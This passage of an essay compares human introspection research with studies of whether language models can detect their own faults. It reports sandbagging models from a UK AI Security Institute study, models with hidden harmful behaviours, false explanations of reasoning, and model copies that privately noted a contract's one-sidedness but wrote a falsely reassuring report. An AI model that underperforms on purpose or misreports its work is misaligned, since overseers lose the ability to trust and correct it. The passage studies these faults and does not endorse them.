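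The adapter also produces false reports. The researchers tested an adapter on two models from a UK AI Security Institute study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the models' replies claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of replies from similar models without that fault. If one model in ten were sandbagging, a single claim would raise the probability that a given model was sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%. The claims were also usually wrong about the details, describing the passwords and subjects of the training examples instead of the models' real behaviour. False reports were especially common when the researchers applied an adapter to the original model.

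### Does an adapter's report count as self-diagnosis?

An introspection adapter's report is a form of self-diagnosis if the information about the particular fault comes from the model. Self-diagnosis in the strict sense excludes outside help, and the adapter depends on hundreds of behaviours that researchers chose and labelled. But the temperature sensor with a gold ingot also depends on outside knowledge, because someone had to measure gold's melting point first. The sensor still detects its own error, because the evidence comes from its own reading.

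Shenoy and colleagues conclude, with good reason, that the adapter mostly brings out information that the model can already access. The same adapter works on many models, so it can't contain a description of each one's behaviour. If it makes two models give different and correct descriptions, the difference must come from their weights. Even very small adapters work to some extent. On Qwen3 14B, the simplest kind of adapter, applied at a single layer, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance.

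However, some correct reports may not require self-knowledge. A model that mentions tidal pools in every answer will probably mention them when asked about itself, just as a model pushed towards "love" may say the word without detecting the push. Such repetition can't easily explain why a model correctly reports a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular request, such as adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling.

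The examples people choose for training the adapter also affect what the model reports as unusual. In an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, including the harmless medical experts and similar versions in the training set reduced correct reports on AuditBench from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, although the models tested were the same. The researchers suspect that so many examples of ordinary helpfulness taught the adapter not to report harmful behaviour.

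Shenoy and colleagues do not claim to have shown privileged access. To show it, they would need to compare the adapter's reports with those of an outside model trained on the same descriptions. If the outside model did just as well, developers could find those flaws without asking a model about itself.

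## How well people know their own minds

Psychologists test human self-knowledge in the same way, by checking whether people explain their own behaviour better than an outsider does. People beat outsiders on some questions and not on others, so there is no single human level of self-knowledge for a machine to reach.

### Slips and confidence

People catch many of their own slips within a fraction of a second. In 1966 Patrick Rabbitt had people press keys in response to signals and found that they could correct their errors quickly without anyone pointing them out. In the early 1990s, groups led by Michael Falkenstein and William Gehring found a corresponding brain signal. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a wave of negative voltage, now called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second of a wrong key press.

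People can produce this signal without noticing their error. In 2001, Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues recorded it even when people moved their eyes the wrong way and didn't notice. A later, positive wave was much stronger for the errors they did notice. Researchers still disagree about how much the early signal weakens when an error goes unnoticed.

A slip of the finger is easy to detect because the person knows the right key and hits the wrong one. Someone who sincerely believes a false date can't detect the error this way, because they have no right answer to compare it with. Language models have the same difficulty with errors they make consistently.

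People's confidence also tends to be higher when they are right. In 2010 Stephen Fleming and colleagues tested 32 people on a visual task and adjusted its difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Even so, people differed widely in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is mixed on whether someone who is good at this in one task, such as judging images, is also good at it in another, such as remembering words.

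The pattern extends to choices that depend on personal taste. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people tended to be more confident in their better choices. But a person can sense that a choice was good without being able to say how they made it.

### Explaining a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In the paper's best-known experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

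Unlike the stocking experiment, a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows included outside observers. Women read a long job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. The researchers measured the real effects by comparing the ratings of women who had read different versions. Observers who never saw the application guessed the effects from a one-line description of each detail.

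| Judgement | Correlation of women's reports with real effects | Correlation of women's reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated with the real effects at 0.98. Both groups could rely on the common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent, and they made similar errors where common knowledge didn't help. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with general theories of cause and effect. For example, someone who is asked why they enjoyed a party thinks of why people enjoy parties and answers that they liked the guests. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as awareness only if it is more accurate than an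 observer's, which is essentially Belinda Li's test of privileged access for language models.

Their evidence is weaker than its reputation. Each correlation in the table is based on only five details, so a result of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. The researchers also averaged the women's reports, which hides any woman who was right about herself. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

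A philosophical paper, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that introspection could reveal a decision process without revealing what caused it, and that the stocking experiment tested only whether shoppers knew the cause. For example, position might have made the last pair seem more finely knitted. A shopper who said she chose it for the knit would then have described her thinking correctly without knowing why the knit looked better. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with self-diagnosis, because a shopper who wants to correct her bias needs to know that position affected her judgement.

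### When people beat observers

Morris and colleagues provide the best evidence that people do have some access to how they choose. People made 100 choices between pairs of homes, which differed in nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Each person then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Another group chose between films.

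The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. When 147 decision scientists predicted the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

The researchers then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers of a similar age and background to the person they judged did no better than other observers. This counts against at least one version of the idea that people did better than observers because they had theories about themselves, such as a city-dweller's belief that she cares little about space.

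The conditions favoured accurate self-reports, because the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the attributes were in plain view. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed at 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as introspective were no more accurate.

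These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. People seem able to report the considerations they weigh deliberately, but not influences they never consider, such as an item's position. A person's hidden biases are mostly influences they never consider.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice if someone switched their choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it.

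People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers included later reports. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

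Other researchers have found the effect, but the detection rate depends heavily on the method. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people in Singapore detected 16.9% of switches at the time, but 75% of participants had reported at least one by the end. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* gives overall detection rates of 34% for neutral faces and 18% for sad ones. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people caught 18.9% of switches at the time and 60.9% at some point.

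The gap between immediate and later reports may mean that people notice a switch and don't mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people choosing between colour photographs on a computer. Participants reported 56% of switches at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 83% of the switches they hadn't reported. Nine of the ten people who had reported none said they thought the switches were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten had nevertheless given reasons for choosing a picture they hadn't chosen.

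People's pupils also widened at switched photographs, including those they didn't report at the time. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the switches and hesitate to say so. But like the brain's error signal, a wider pupil doesn't prove conscious detection. People who identified a switch later may also have only remembered which picture they had picked. With black-and-white faces, they identified only 29% of the unreported switches afterwards.

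Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after his experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as an explanation. His participants also had less reason for suspicion, because a card trick made the switch seem physically impossible. Choice blindness is therefore probably real but less common than the original figure suggests. The studies also show how hard it is, in people as in models, to tell whether a fault went undetected or just unreported.

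### Seeing bias in others

In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several common biases to participants, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On average, participants rated themselves as less prone to these biases than other people. In another of their experiments, most participants who had rated themselves favourably compared with their peers maintained that their ratings were accurate, even after reading about the tendency to rate oneself this way.

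Pronin's explanation for this bias blind spot is that people judge others by their behavior but search their own thoughts for signs of bias. If a bias produces no conscious thoughts, they find nothing and conclude that they are unbiased.

The bias blind spot appears in childhood and is also found among experts. Elashi and Mills (2015), in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, found it in children aged seven to ten. Scientists surveyed for *Biases in ecological research* rated their own studies as much less at risk of bias than other people's, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Any one of these scientists could be right about their own studies, and people who answer a survey about bias may be unusually careful.

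The size of such differences can depend on how researchers ask. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports three replications of Pronin and Kugler's related finding that people consider their own lives less predictable than other people's. The effect was considerably smaller than in the original study. It was weak or absent when the same people rated both themselves and others, perhaps because the direct comparison prompted them to correct their bias.

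### Traits that friends judge better

People judge some of their own traits less accurately than others do. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire collected ratings of 165 students from the students themselves, their friends and people they had just met. She compared these ratings with the students' behaviour in the laboratory and their test results. The students were the best judges of their own anxiety and self-esteem. Friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. For outgoing behaviour, such as talkativeness, all three groups were about equally accurate.

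Vazire attributes the pattern to how visible a trait is to others and how much people care about whether they have it. An anxious person can hide the anxiety from friends but still feels it. Intelligence is easier for others to see, and people care so much about being intelligent that they find it hard to judge themselves impartially. The study covered only students and a few hours of behaviour, but a review of many studies by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones, published the same year, had similar results. Other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted that person's academic and job performance better than self-ratings did.

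### What introspection might be

The oldest of several philosophical accounts of introspection holds that the mind detects its own states directly, much as the eyes detect objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) quotes John Locke, who called this faculty "internal Sense" in 1690. The account fits sharp pains and songs stuck in the head, which people can report without watching their own behaviour. It fits the stocking experiment badly unless the inner sense covers only some states. Nisbett and Wilson accepted such a limit. They thought people could report their sensations and attitudes with near certainty and lacked access only to their causes.

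Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He accepts that people can introspect their inner speech and mental images, but argues that they work out their own beliefs and desires by interpretation, just as they work out other people's. The psychologist Alison Gopnik's work supports a view of this kind. She found that children start to recognise their own past false beliefs at about the same age as they recognise other people's. For example, a young child who opens a sweet box and finds pencils may insist that she had expected pencils.

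Morris and colleagues found that people explained their choices better than observers who saw the same choices. This is compatible with Carruthers's view, because the observers couldn't hear what people said to themselves while choosing. Someone who thinks "not next to that road" has evidence about her priorities that an observer lacks, and she could still be interpreting it. The experiment therefore shows that people have private information, but not how they use it.

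Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people reliably report even their current experience. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he points out that many people think they see a wide area clearly at any moment. They can test this by looking straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side. Most are surprised by how close to the centre of their vision it must come before they can identify it.

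One reply is that these people are wrong about how vision works in general but can still report particular moments accurately. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to get such reports by having people carry a beeper that sounds at random, note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and discuss it in careful interviews. Schwitzgebel remains sceptical, and the matter is hard to settle because nobody can observe the experience independently of the person's report. By contrast, researchers can compare a language model's reports about its activations with the activations themselves, though they can't check whether the model has experiences.

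### How models compare

Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, models give plausible but false reasons for what they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added numbers by the method taught in school when it had used a different one. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation fits both cases, since the reasons come from a general theory of how people choose stockings or add numbers rather than from observing what happened.

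Outsiders also often do as well as the person or model itself. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting when Llama would give in to a user. People and models have their clearest advantage over outsiders when they report something they are actively using. A person choosing a home is weighing the kitchen against the traffic, and a model predicting its next answer may already be computing that answer. The advantage tends to shrink or disappear for influences that people and models never consider and for some of their lasting tendencies.

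People and AI models are also both biased towards flattering descriptions of themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* found this bias in models, but its causes may differ from those in people. People have a self-image to protect, whereas a model may describe itself favourably because its developers rewarded descriptions of a helpful and honest assistant.

The likeness between people and language models is weaker for traits such as anxiety, which people judge better in themselves than their friends do. Some of their evidence is physical, such as a racing heart that nobody else can feel. They also remember how they felt on many earlier occasions. A language model has no body, and it has no information about its earlier conversations, such as whether it gave in to five users last week, unless the software around it supplies a record.

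Other people often correct a person's self-image. A man who thinks he is a good listener may hear otherwise from his wife, and he can remember the remark and pay attention to how he listens. A user can also tell a model that it flatters people, but the model won't have access to that remark in the next conversation unless it is stored.

Models also learn words for inner states differently from children. An adult says "that must hurt" when a child has just fallen, which ties the word to the child's own pain. A language model learns the word from millions of descriptions of other people's pain, and nothing in pre-training ties the word to a state of the model. Its self-descriptions may therefore become fluent before they become accurate. Researchers can train models to connect words to states that the researchers can measure, as Geiping did when he trained models to report which of their experts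 they had used.

### Could models introspect better than people?

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may be able to introspect, and perhaps more reliably than people. They consider five objections:

- The training data contain no direct route to self-knowledge.
- A model's knowledge is static, while mental states change.
- Reinforcement learning distorts what models say about themselves.
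- Models deny having inner experience.
- Models only imitate language without understanding it.

Cappelen and Dever reject all five, and later experiments support their position on some points. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations change, and concept injection experiments show that these changes can affect its reports. Training does distort self-reports, since removing Gemma's tendency to refuse made it detect many more injections, but that also makes a model's denial weak evidence that it has nothing to report.

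Their boldest claim is that models may develop better theories of mind than people have, because of their processing power and skill at finding patterns. If Carruthers is right that people know their own beliefs by interpretation, a model that interprets better than people do could also know itself better. A model that has learned from millions of accounts of human error might also avoid some of the mistaken theories that misled Nisbett and Wilson's subjects.

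However, a better theory of mind would improve a model's understanding of other systems as much as its understanding of itself. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, that would make it a good psychologist rather than a good introspector. A model also can't use a general theory to find a flaw peculiar to itself unless it has evidence of that flaw. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. To support Cappelen and Dever's claim, models would have to outperform outside observers by more than people do. On questions about their own flaws, models have often failed to outperform outside observers at all.

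## Loss of insight in illness and brain damage, and its machine counterpart

Healthy people misjudge some of their traits and biases, but brain damage can leave someone unaware that they can't move an arm. Neurologists call unawareness of one's own impairment anosognosia. Joseph Babinski coined the term in 1914 to describe two patients whose left side was paralyzed after a stroke, according to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*. Some AI researchers now apply the term to language models.

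### Unaware of a paralysed arm

Suppose a stroke has paralysed a woman's left arm and leg. When her doctor asks about them, she says they are fine and she can climb stairs. When he asks her to clap, only her right hand moves, yet she may insist that she clapped.

*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports that estimates of how often patients are unaware of their paralysis after damage to the right side of the brain range from 15% to 54.1%, depending on the test. The estimates also depend on when patients are tested, because the condition often fades within weeks.

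The simplest test is an interview scored from 0 to 3. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked how they are, 1 if they mention it only when asked about their limbs, 2 if they admit it only after an examination shows it, and 3 if they never admit it. Another test shows patients drawings of two-handed tasks and compares their ratings of their own ability with a caregiver's ratings of them. This test, which depends less on speech, found signs of anosognosia in 40% of 33 patients with damage to the left side of the brain. Spoken interviews had made the condition look rarer in such patients.

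Awareness can also be partial. A patient may admit to trouble moving her hand but claim to manage all her daily activities, or recognise that her leg is paralysed but not her arm. Some patients deny their paralysis but act as if they know about it. In one study of 73 people with brain damage, participants judged the difficulty of everyday tasks as well as healthy people did, but 31% misjudged how hard the tasks would be for themselves.

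### Why patients don't notice

A leading explanation is that the brain fails to compare the movement a person intended with the one that happened. Normally, the brain predicts what a movement will feel like and checks the prediction against signals from the senses. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* describes how small mismatches help the brain adjust the movement without the person noticing, while large ones reach awareness. If a stroke damages this comparison, the patient may still plan to lift her arm and predict the sensation, but her brain doesn't detect the mismatch when the arm stays still, so the prediction feels like a real movement.

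An experiment by Francesca Garbarini and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the healthy hand while drawing circles with the paralysed one. Only the healthy hand moved, but its lines bent into ovals, as they do when a healthy person draws both shapes at once. The patients therefore seem to have planned the circles, not just claimed to have drawn them.

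A failed comparison can't fully explain anosognosia. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* notes that many people with paralysis are fully aware of it, so anosognosia must require some further damage, perhaps to the insula, a region involved in sensing the body. A failed comparison also doesn't explain why a patient still believes her arm moves after a doctor has shown her that it doesn't.

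The two-factor theory of delusion addresses this second problem. Its standard example is the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a loved one. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* explains that familiar faces normally produce a stronger bodily response than unfamiliar ones, but people with this delusion don't show this difference. The first factor is therefore an odd experience, in which a man's wife looks right but feels like a stranger. The second is a failure to reject a false explanation of that experience. A man with only the first factor doesn't conclude that his wife is an impostor.

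In a paralyzed patient, the first factor could be the false feeling of movement. The second would keep her from rejecting the belief that her arm works. When a doctor shows her that the arm isn't moving, she may blame a current or past ailment, such as arthritis. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* suggests that memories of earlier health make the belief harder to change.

The second factor is the weaker part of the theory. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* points out that a general fault in reasoning should affect many beliefs, yet some patients reason normally about everything except their delusion. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* reports Ryan McKay's objection that patients accept the odd evidence that starts the delusion, so it is unclear why they can't accept later evidence against it. He suggests that they favour explanations that fit the odd experience,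 however unlikely. Some philosophers think the odd experience is enough to explain the delusion and reject the second factor.

Patients might instead be protecting themselves from distress. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives about stroke patients' personalities before the stroke and found that patients with anosognosia had more often coped with problems by denying them. But the relatives already knew how the patients were behaving after the stroke, which may have biased their memories. Self-protection also doesn't easily explain why someone would deny that her arm is paralysed but admit that her leg is.

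### Insight in psychosis

In psychiatry, insight means recognising that one is ill and that one's symptoms belong to the illness. Clinicians pay particular attention to it in psychosis, which can involve hearing voices or having delusions. The psychiatrist Anthony David proposed in 1990 that insight has three components: recognising that one has a mental illness, recognising unusual experiences as symptoms of it, and accepting treatment. On this account, a woman who hears voices might realise that they come from her own mind but not think she is ill.

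*Insight dimensions and cognitive function in psychosis* describes lack of insight as the most prevalent symptom in psychosis. It tends to be worse in schizophrenia than in other psychotic disorders, but it isn't one of the criteria for diagnosing schizophrenia, and many people with mental illness recognise that they are ill. *Role of Clinical Insight at First Month in Predicting Relapse* reports that insight improves in most patients within months of a first episode of psychosis, though it may later decline. Patients with good insight tend to have milder symptoms but more depression, perhaps because they are more aware of what the illness means for their lives.

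Clinicians often measure insight with a seven-level item of the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a standard rating of schizophrenia symptoms published in 1987. *Removing Compliance* explains that patients at level 6 deny ever having had a psychiatric disorder, symptoms or a need for treatment, but still comply with treatment. Refusing treatment moves them to level 7. Two patients with the same beliefs can therefore get different scores because only one takes the medication.

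### Is insight just agreement with the doctor?

Using compliance with treatment as a measure of insight is controversial. A patient might refuse a drug because of its side effects while accepting that she is ill, or take it only to leave hospital. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring awareness of illness separately from acceptance of treatment.

*Insight in obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports that some patients object to the concept of insight. They argue that "insight" just means agreeing with the doctor, and that using it to dismiss their own account is unjust and violates their right to self-determination. They want services to listen to extreme experiences and explore them instead of denying that they are real. *The assessment of insight across cultures* raises a related concern about applying the same criteria everywhere. A patient might realise that something is wrong and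 seek help, but explain it in terms that her community shares and her psychiatrist doesn't.

Patients who lack insight tend to recover less well, so defenders of the concept can argue that it predicts something important. But if the insight score includes compliance with treatment, part of this link may only show that treatment works. Some people at risk of mental illness also accept the clinical definition and want a psychiatrist to make temporary decisions for them in an emergency. That is a good reason to offer them this arrangement, but it doesn't show that everyone who disagrees lacks insight.

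The objection is much weaker for paralysis, because anyone can see whether an arm moves. Faults in language models also vary in how much judgment it takes to identify them. Researchers can verify that a model has made an arithmetic error, but they have to decide how much agreement with users counts as flattery.

### What restores awareness

Some patients with anosognosia recover awareness by watching themselves on video. In 2009 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues described one whose awareness returned when she saw a recording of herself. Video may help because it shows the arm from outside, when the patient isn't trying to move it, so no predicted movement competes with what she sees. Sahba Besharati and colleagues also reported improvement with video in 2015. These reports cover individual patients, so they don't show how often the method works.

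Metacognitive training teaches patients with psychosis about common thinking errors, such as jumping to conclusions from little evidence. In 2022, Penney and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found that the training made delusions less severe on average. Less severe delusions don't necessarily mean that patients recognise they are ill, though a weaker delusion may be easier to question. Trials need comparison groups because insight often improves in the months after a first episode even without training.

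### Language models with less precise weights

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, tested whether language models can detect a lasting change to their own weights. They changed the weights by quantization, which stores them at lower precision to save memory. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. If the available values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2.

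The researchers quantized four open models with three methods. The simplest rounds each weight to the nearest available value, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to choose a better approximation. The table shows the average effect on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Score at 16 bits | Change at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 61.6 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | −0.1 | −4.6 |
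| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | −6.4 | −11.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −15.7 |

The averages don't show how much the losses varied between methods. Qwen3 32B lost 43.3 points with simple rounding to 4 bits but only 1.3 with GPTQ. Almost all of Gemma's losses came from AWQ.

Izawa and colleagues asked each model whether it had been modified internally, whether it was quantized, and whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They asked each question in 240 ways, varying the wording and the order of the options. The 8-bit models answered much like the 16-bit originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3 8B reported quantization more often, but the answers from Llama and Qwen3 32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely between quantization methods. The researchers attribute the changes to generally poorer performance, not to awareness of the damage.

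They then tried something like the video treatment, showing each model an answer it had written to an ordinary question before asking it the questions about itself. This brought no consistent improvement.

Quantization nevertheless left a clear trace in the models' activations. The researchers gave the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions identical prompts and trained a probe on the activations to tell the versions apart. Before the first quantized layer, the probe was right 33.3% of the time, the same as guessing. Immediately after that layer, its accuracy was nearly 100%, and it stayed above 80% through the rest of the model. The activations differed mainly in direction, not size.

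The models' text contained almost no trace of which version had written it. When the 16-bit model read answers written by all three versions, a probe on its activations identified the version just under 40% of the time. Fine-tuning the 16-bit model to identify the version from a single answer raised its accuracy only to 35–39%. It did better when it was given one answer from each version and asked to pick out a particular one. It was then right 61–63% of the time, and it identified the 4-bit answer in over 85% of cases. A damaged model working alone has no other versions' answers to compare with its own.

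The damage was mild, which makes its weak trace in the text less surprising. For these tests the researchers used a form of GPTQ that lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at most 4.3 points, even at 4 bits. They also removed garbled and repetitive answers before the fine-tuning. Reading one slightly worse answer is therefore not much like watching a video in which one's arm plainly doesn't move. A fairer comparison would be to show a badly damaged model a long list of its own failures.

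### Learning the label without detecting the damage

Izawa and colleagues next trained an adapter to report the number of bits, using the same adapter on all three versions of a model. Every version received the same text, so the adapter could get the answer only from the activations. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even for new wordings of the question. When they repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance, which confirms that the adapter had detected a real difference between the versions.

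But the adapter worked only for the kind of quantization used in training. It labelled all the 8-bit versions of models quantized with AWQ or simple rounding as 16-bit. Even within GPTQ, changing the number of weights that share a scale sharply reduced its accuracy. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ didn't solve the problem. Training also made the models more likely to report an abnormality when they had none, so they had learned to match particular patterns with particular answers rather than to recognise damage.

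Similarly, Beccherle and colleagues warn that repeated interviews may teach patients with anosognosia the answers doctors expect, so that the patients seem to have recovered when they haven't. A better test for both patients and models uses a form of the problem they haven't met before.

Izawa and colleagues conclude that different kinds of quantization leave no common trace. Their results don't establish this, because an adapter trained on only one or two methods could miss a pattern shared by all of them. Izawa and colleagues propose having a model memorise the activations of its unquantized version and report any departure from them, which would give it a built-in standard, like the gold in the temperature sensor. The tests used models with at most 32 billion weights and with reasoning switched off, so larger models that reason before answering might do better.

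### Seeing a fault without concern

Babinski also described patients who acknowledge their paralysis but seem indifferent to it, a condition called anosodiaphoria. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) applies this term to language models that record a problem and then leave it out of their report.

Fukui planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. In one contract, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. Ten models and model settings reviewed each document in two ways. In the first, one copy of the model read everything. In the second, five copies each reviewed different sections without being told about the division, and the software combined their reviews.

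Nine of the ten found 62–79% of the contradictions when one copy read the whole document, but at most 26% when copies divided the work. GPT-5's detection rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%, and Claude Opus 4.7's, with reasoning on, from 76.9% to 26.2%. Some of the section labels given to the copies did not match the documents, so Fukui corrected them and repeated the test with one model and two documents. Detection still fell, from 87.5% to 15.0%.

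Most of this loss occurs because each copy reads only part of the contract, not because the copies are indifferent. A copy that reads only the arbitration clause can't detect that another clause contradicts it. The comparison with anosodiaphoria rests on a few individual runs. In one, copies of Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in private notes that every imbalance in the contract favoured the same party, and that this was visible only by comparing several sections. Their final report included none of the four planted contradictions, and the copies praised the quality of the work in their closing remarks.

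Fukui concludes that the model detected the defect but didn't treat it as important. The notes are weak evidence for this, because a contract can favour one party without contradicting itself. Recognising that a contract is one-sided isn't the same as recognising that two clauses name different places for settling a dispute. Fukui also couldn't measure how often falsely reassuring reports occur. When an automated judge flagged a report as false reassurance, it was right only 17–50% of the time, depending on its instructions, and a search for reassuring phrases mostly found ordinary agreement.

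The fault was also in a contract, whereas anosodiaphoria is indifference to one's own impairment. A closer machine example is GPT-5 Thinking, which noted that its word counts might be wrong and then printed exact counts in its letter. Even there, "indifference" would describe only the behaviour. Fukui likewise uses the clinical term as an analogy and doesn't claim that models have feelings.

### Where the comparison holds

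Anosognosia shows how a fault can damage the means of detecting it. A patient can't rely on her sense of movement to discover that it is wrong. Similarly, a language model uses the same weights to answer a question and to judge the answer, so whatever caused it to give a false date can also cause it to confirm that date. Asking the patient or the model to try harder may not help.

The comparison also suggests that self-awareness is not a single ability. Izawa and colleagues cite evidence that patients can be unaware of a problem with movement but aware of one with vision or touch, and the reverse. Similarly, training a model to report one internal state often doesn't help it report another.

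Some patients deny their paralysis but act as if they know about it, which shows that their hidden awareness affects what they do. A probe can find a trace of quantization in a model's activations, but it can't show that the trace affects the model's behaviour. A closer match to these patients would be a quantized model that said it was undamaged but chose easier tasks or asked for help more often than the original. The study didn't test for this.

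### Where it misleads

A stroke patient who can't move her arm could move it before the stroke. That earlier ability gives doctors a baseline and may also explain why she still believes she can move it. If a model learned to flatter people in training, there may never have been a version that could converse without flattering, so it may have no healthy earlier state to remember or return to. When the damage comes from quantization, researchers can run the original model beside the damaged one, but the damaged model has no record of the original's activations.

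The causes differ too. In anosognosia, a stroke damages brain networks that used to monitor the body, whereas Izawa and colleagues suspect that language models never developed such monitoring for their weights. Doctors can hope that a patient's awareness will return as the brain recovers. A model's weights stay the same unless someone changes them, and if Izawa and colleagues are right, training would have to create the ability rather than restore it.

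Illness also involves harm to the person who has it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites Jerome Wakefield's definition of disorder as harmful dysfunction and leaves open whether a machine can be harmed. Nobody has shown that a quantized model suffers from its condition. Its mistakes may harm its users, but calling the model ill doesn't help explain that harm.

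### Catalogues of machine disorders

Several researchers have nevertheless proposed psychiatric classifications for AI. An early example is *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018). *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) lists 32 dysfunctions in seven groups and gives many of them Latin names. It calls the invention of plausible falsehoods *Confabulatio Simulata*, and getting stuck in repetitive reasoning Obsessive-Computational Disorder. It presents the comparison with mental illness only as an analogy and is based on published research and incident reports, not experiments.

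Such a list can help developers remember what to test for. It has separate entries for two faults that are easy to confuse, giving a misleading account of one's reasoning and hiding one's abilities. But a new name for hallucination doesn't explain why a model hallucinates, and developers can't tell from a label based on behaviour whether a model lacks information about its fault or is withholding it.

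*M-CARE* (2026) tries to solve this by classifying 20 cases by cause instead of symptom. It draws on the example of fevers, which doctors once grouped by timing, even though malaria, typhoid and heart infections can produce similar patterns and need different treatments. Similarly, a model might behave badly because of its instructions or its weights. New instructions may fix the first problem, while the second may require more training. A simple check is to start a new conversation without the suspect instructions and see whether the behaviour returns.

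Schulz and Scheuber set a higher standard for claims that a machine shares a human psychiatric process. They ask researchers to compare the machine with an identical copy that didn't go through whatever changed it, rule out other explanations, and test the proposed human process against competing processes. For language models, the main alternative explanation is that the model is just continuing a familiar kind of text.

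In one study, GPT-4 scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and then less anxious after reading a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 could therefore have produced its scores from what it had learned about people, without any state resembling anxiety. None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber examined had ruled out this explanation. Three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, but none of those tests was conclusive.

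The quantization study avoids the problem of familiar text because every version of a model received the same questions, and the 16-bit original served as the undamaged copy for comparison. The study shows that the models' failure resembles anosognosia in outcome, but not whether it does in other ways. Researchers could test this by showing a badly damaged model its own answers beside those of the original. If the model had failed to report the damage only because it had nothing to compare its answers with, it should now report it. If it still denied the damage and gave other reasons for its worse answers, it would look more like a patient who blames arthritis for a motionless arm.

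## What an outside audit has to supply

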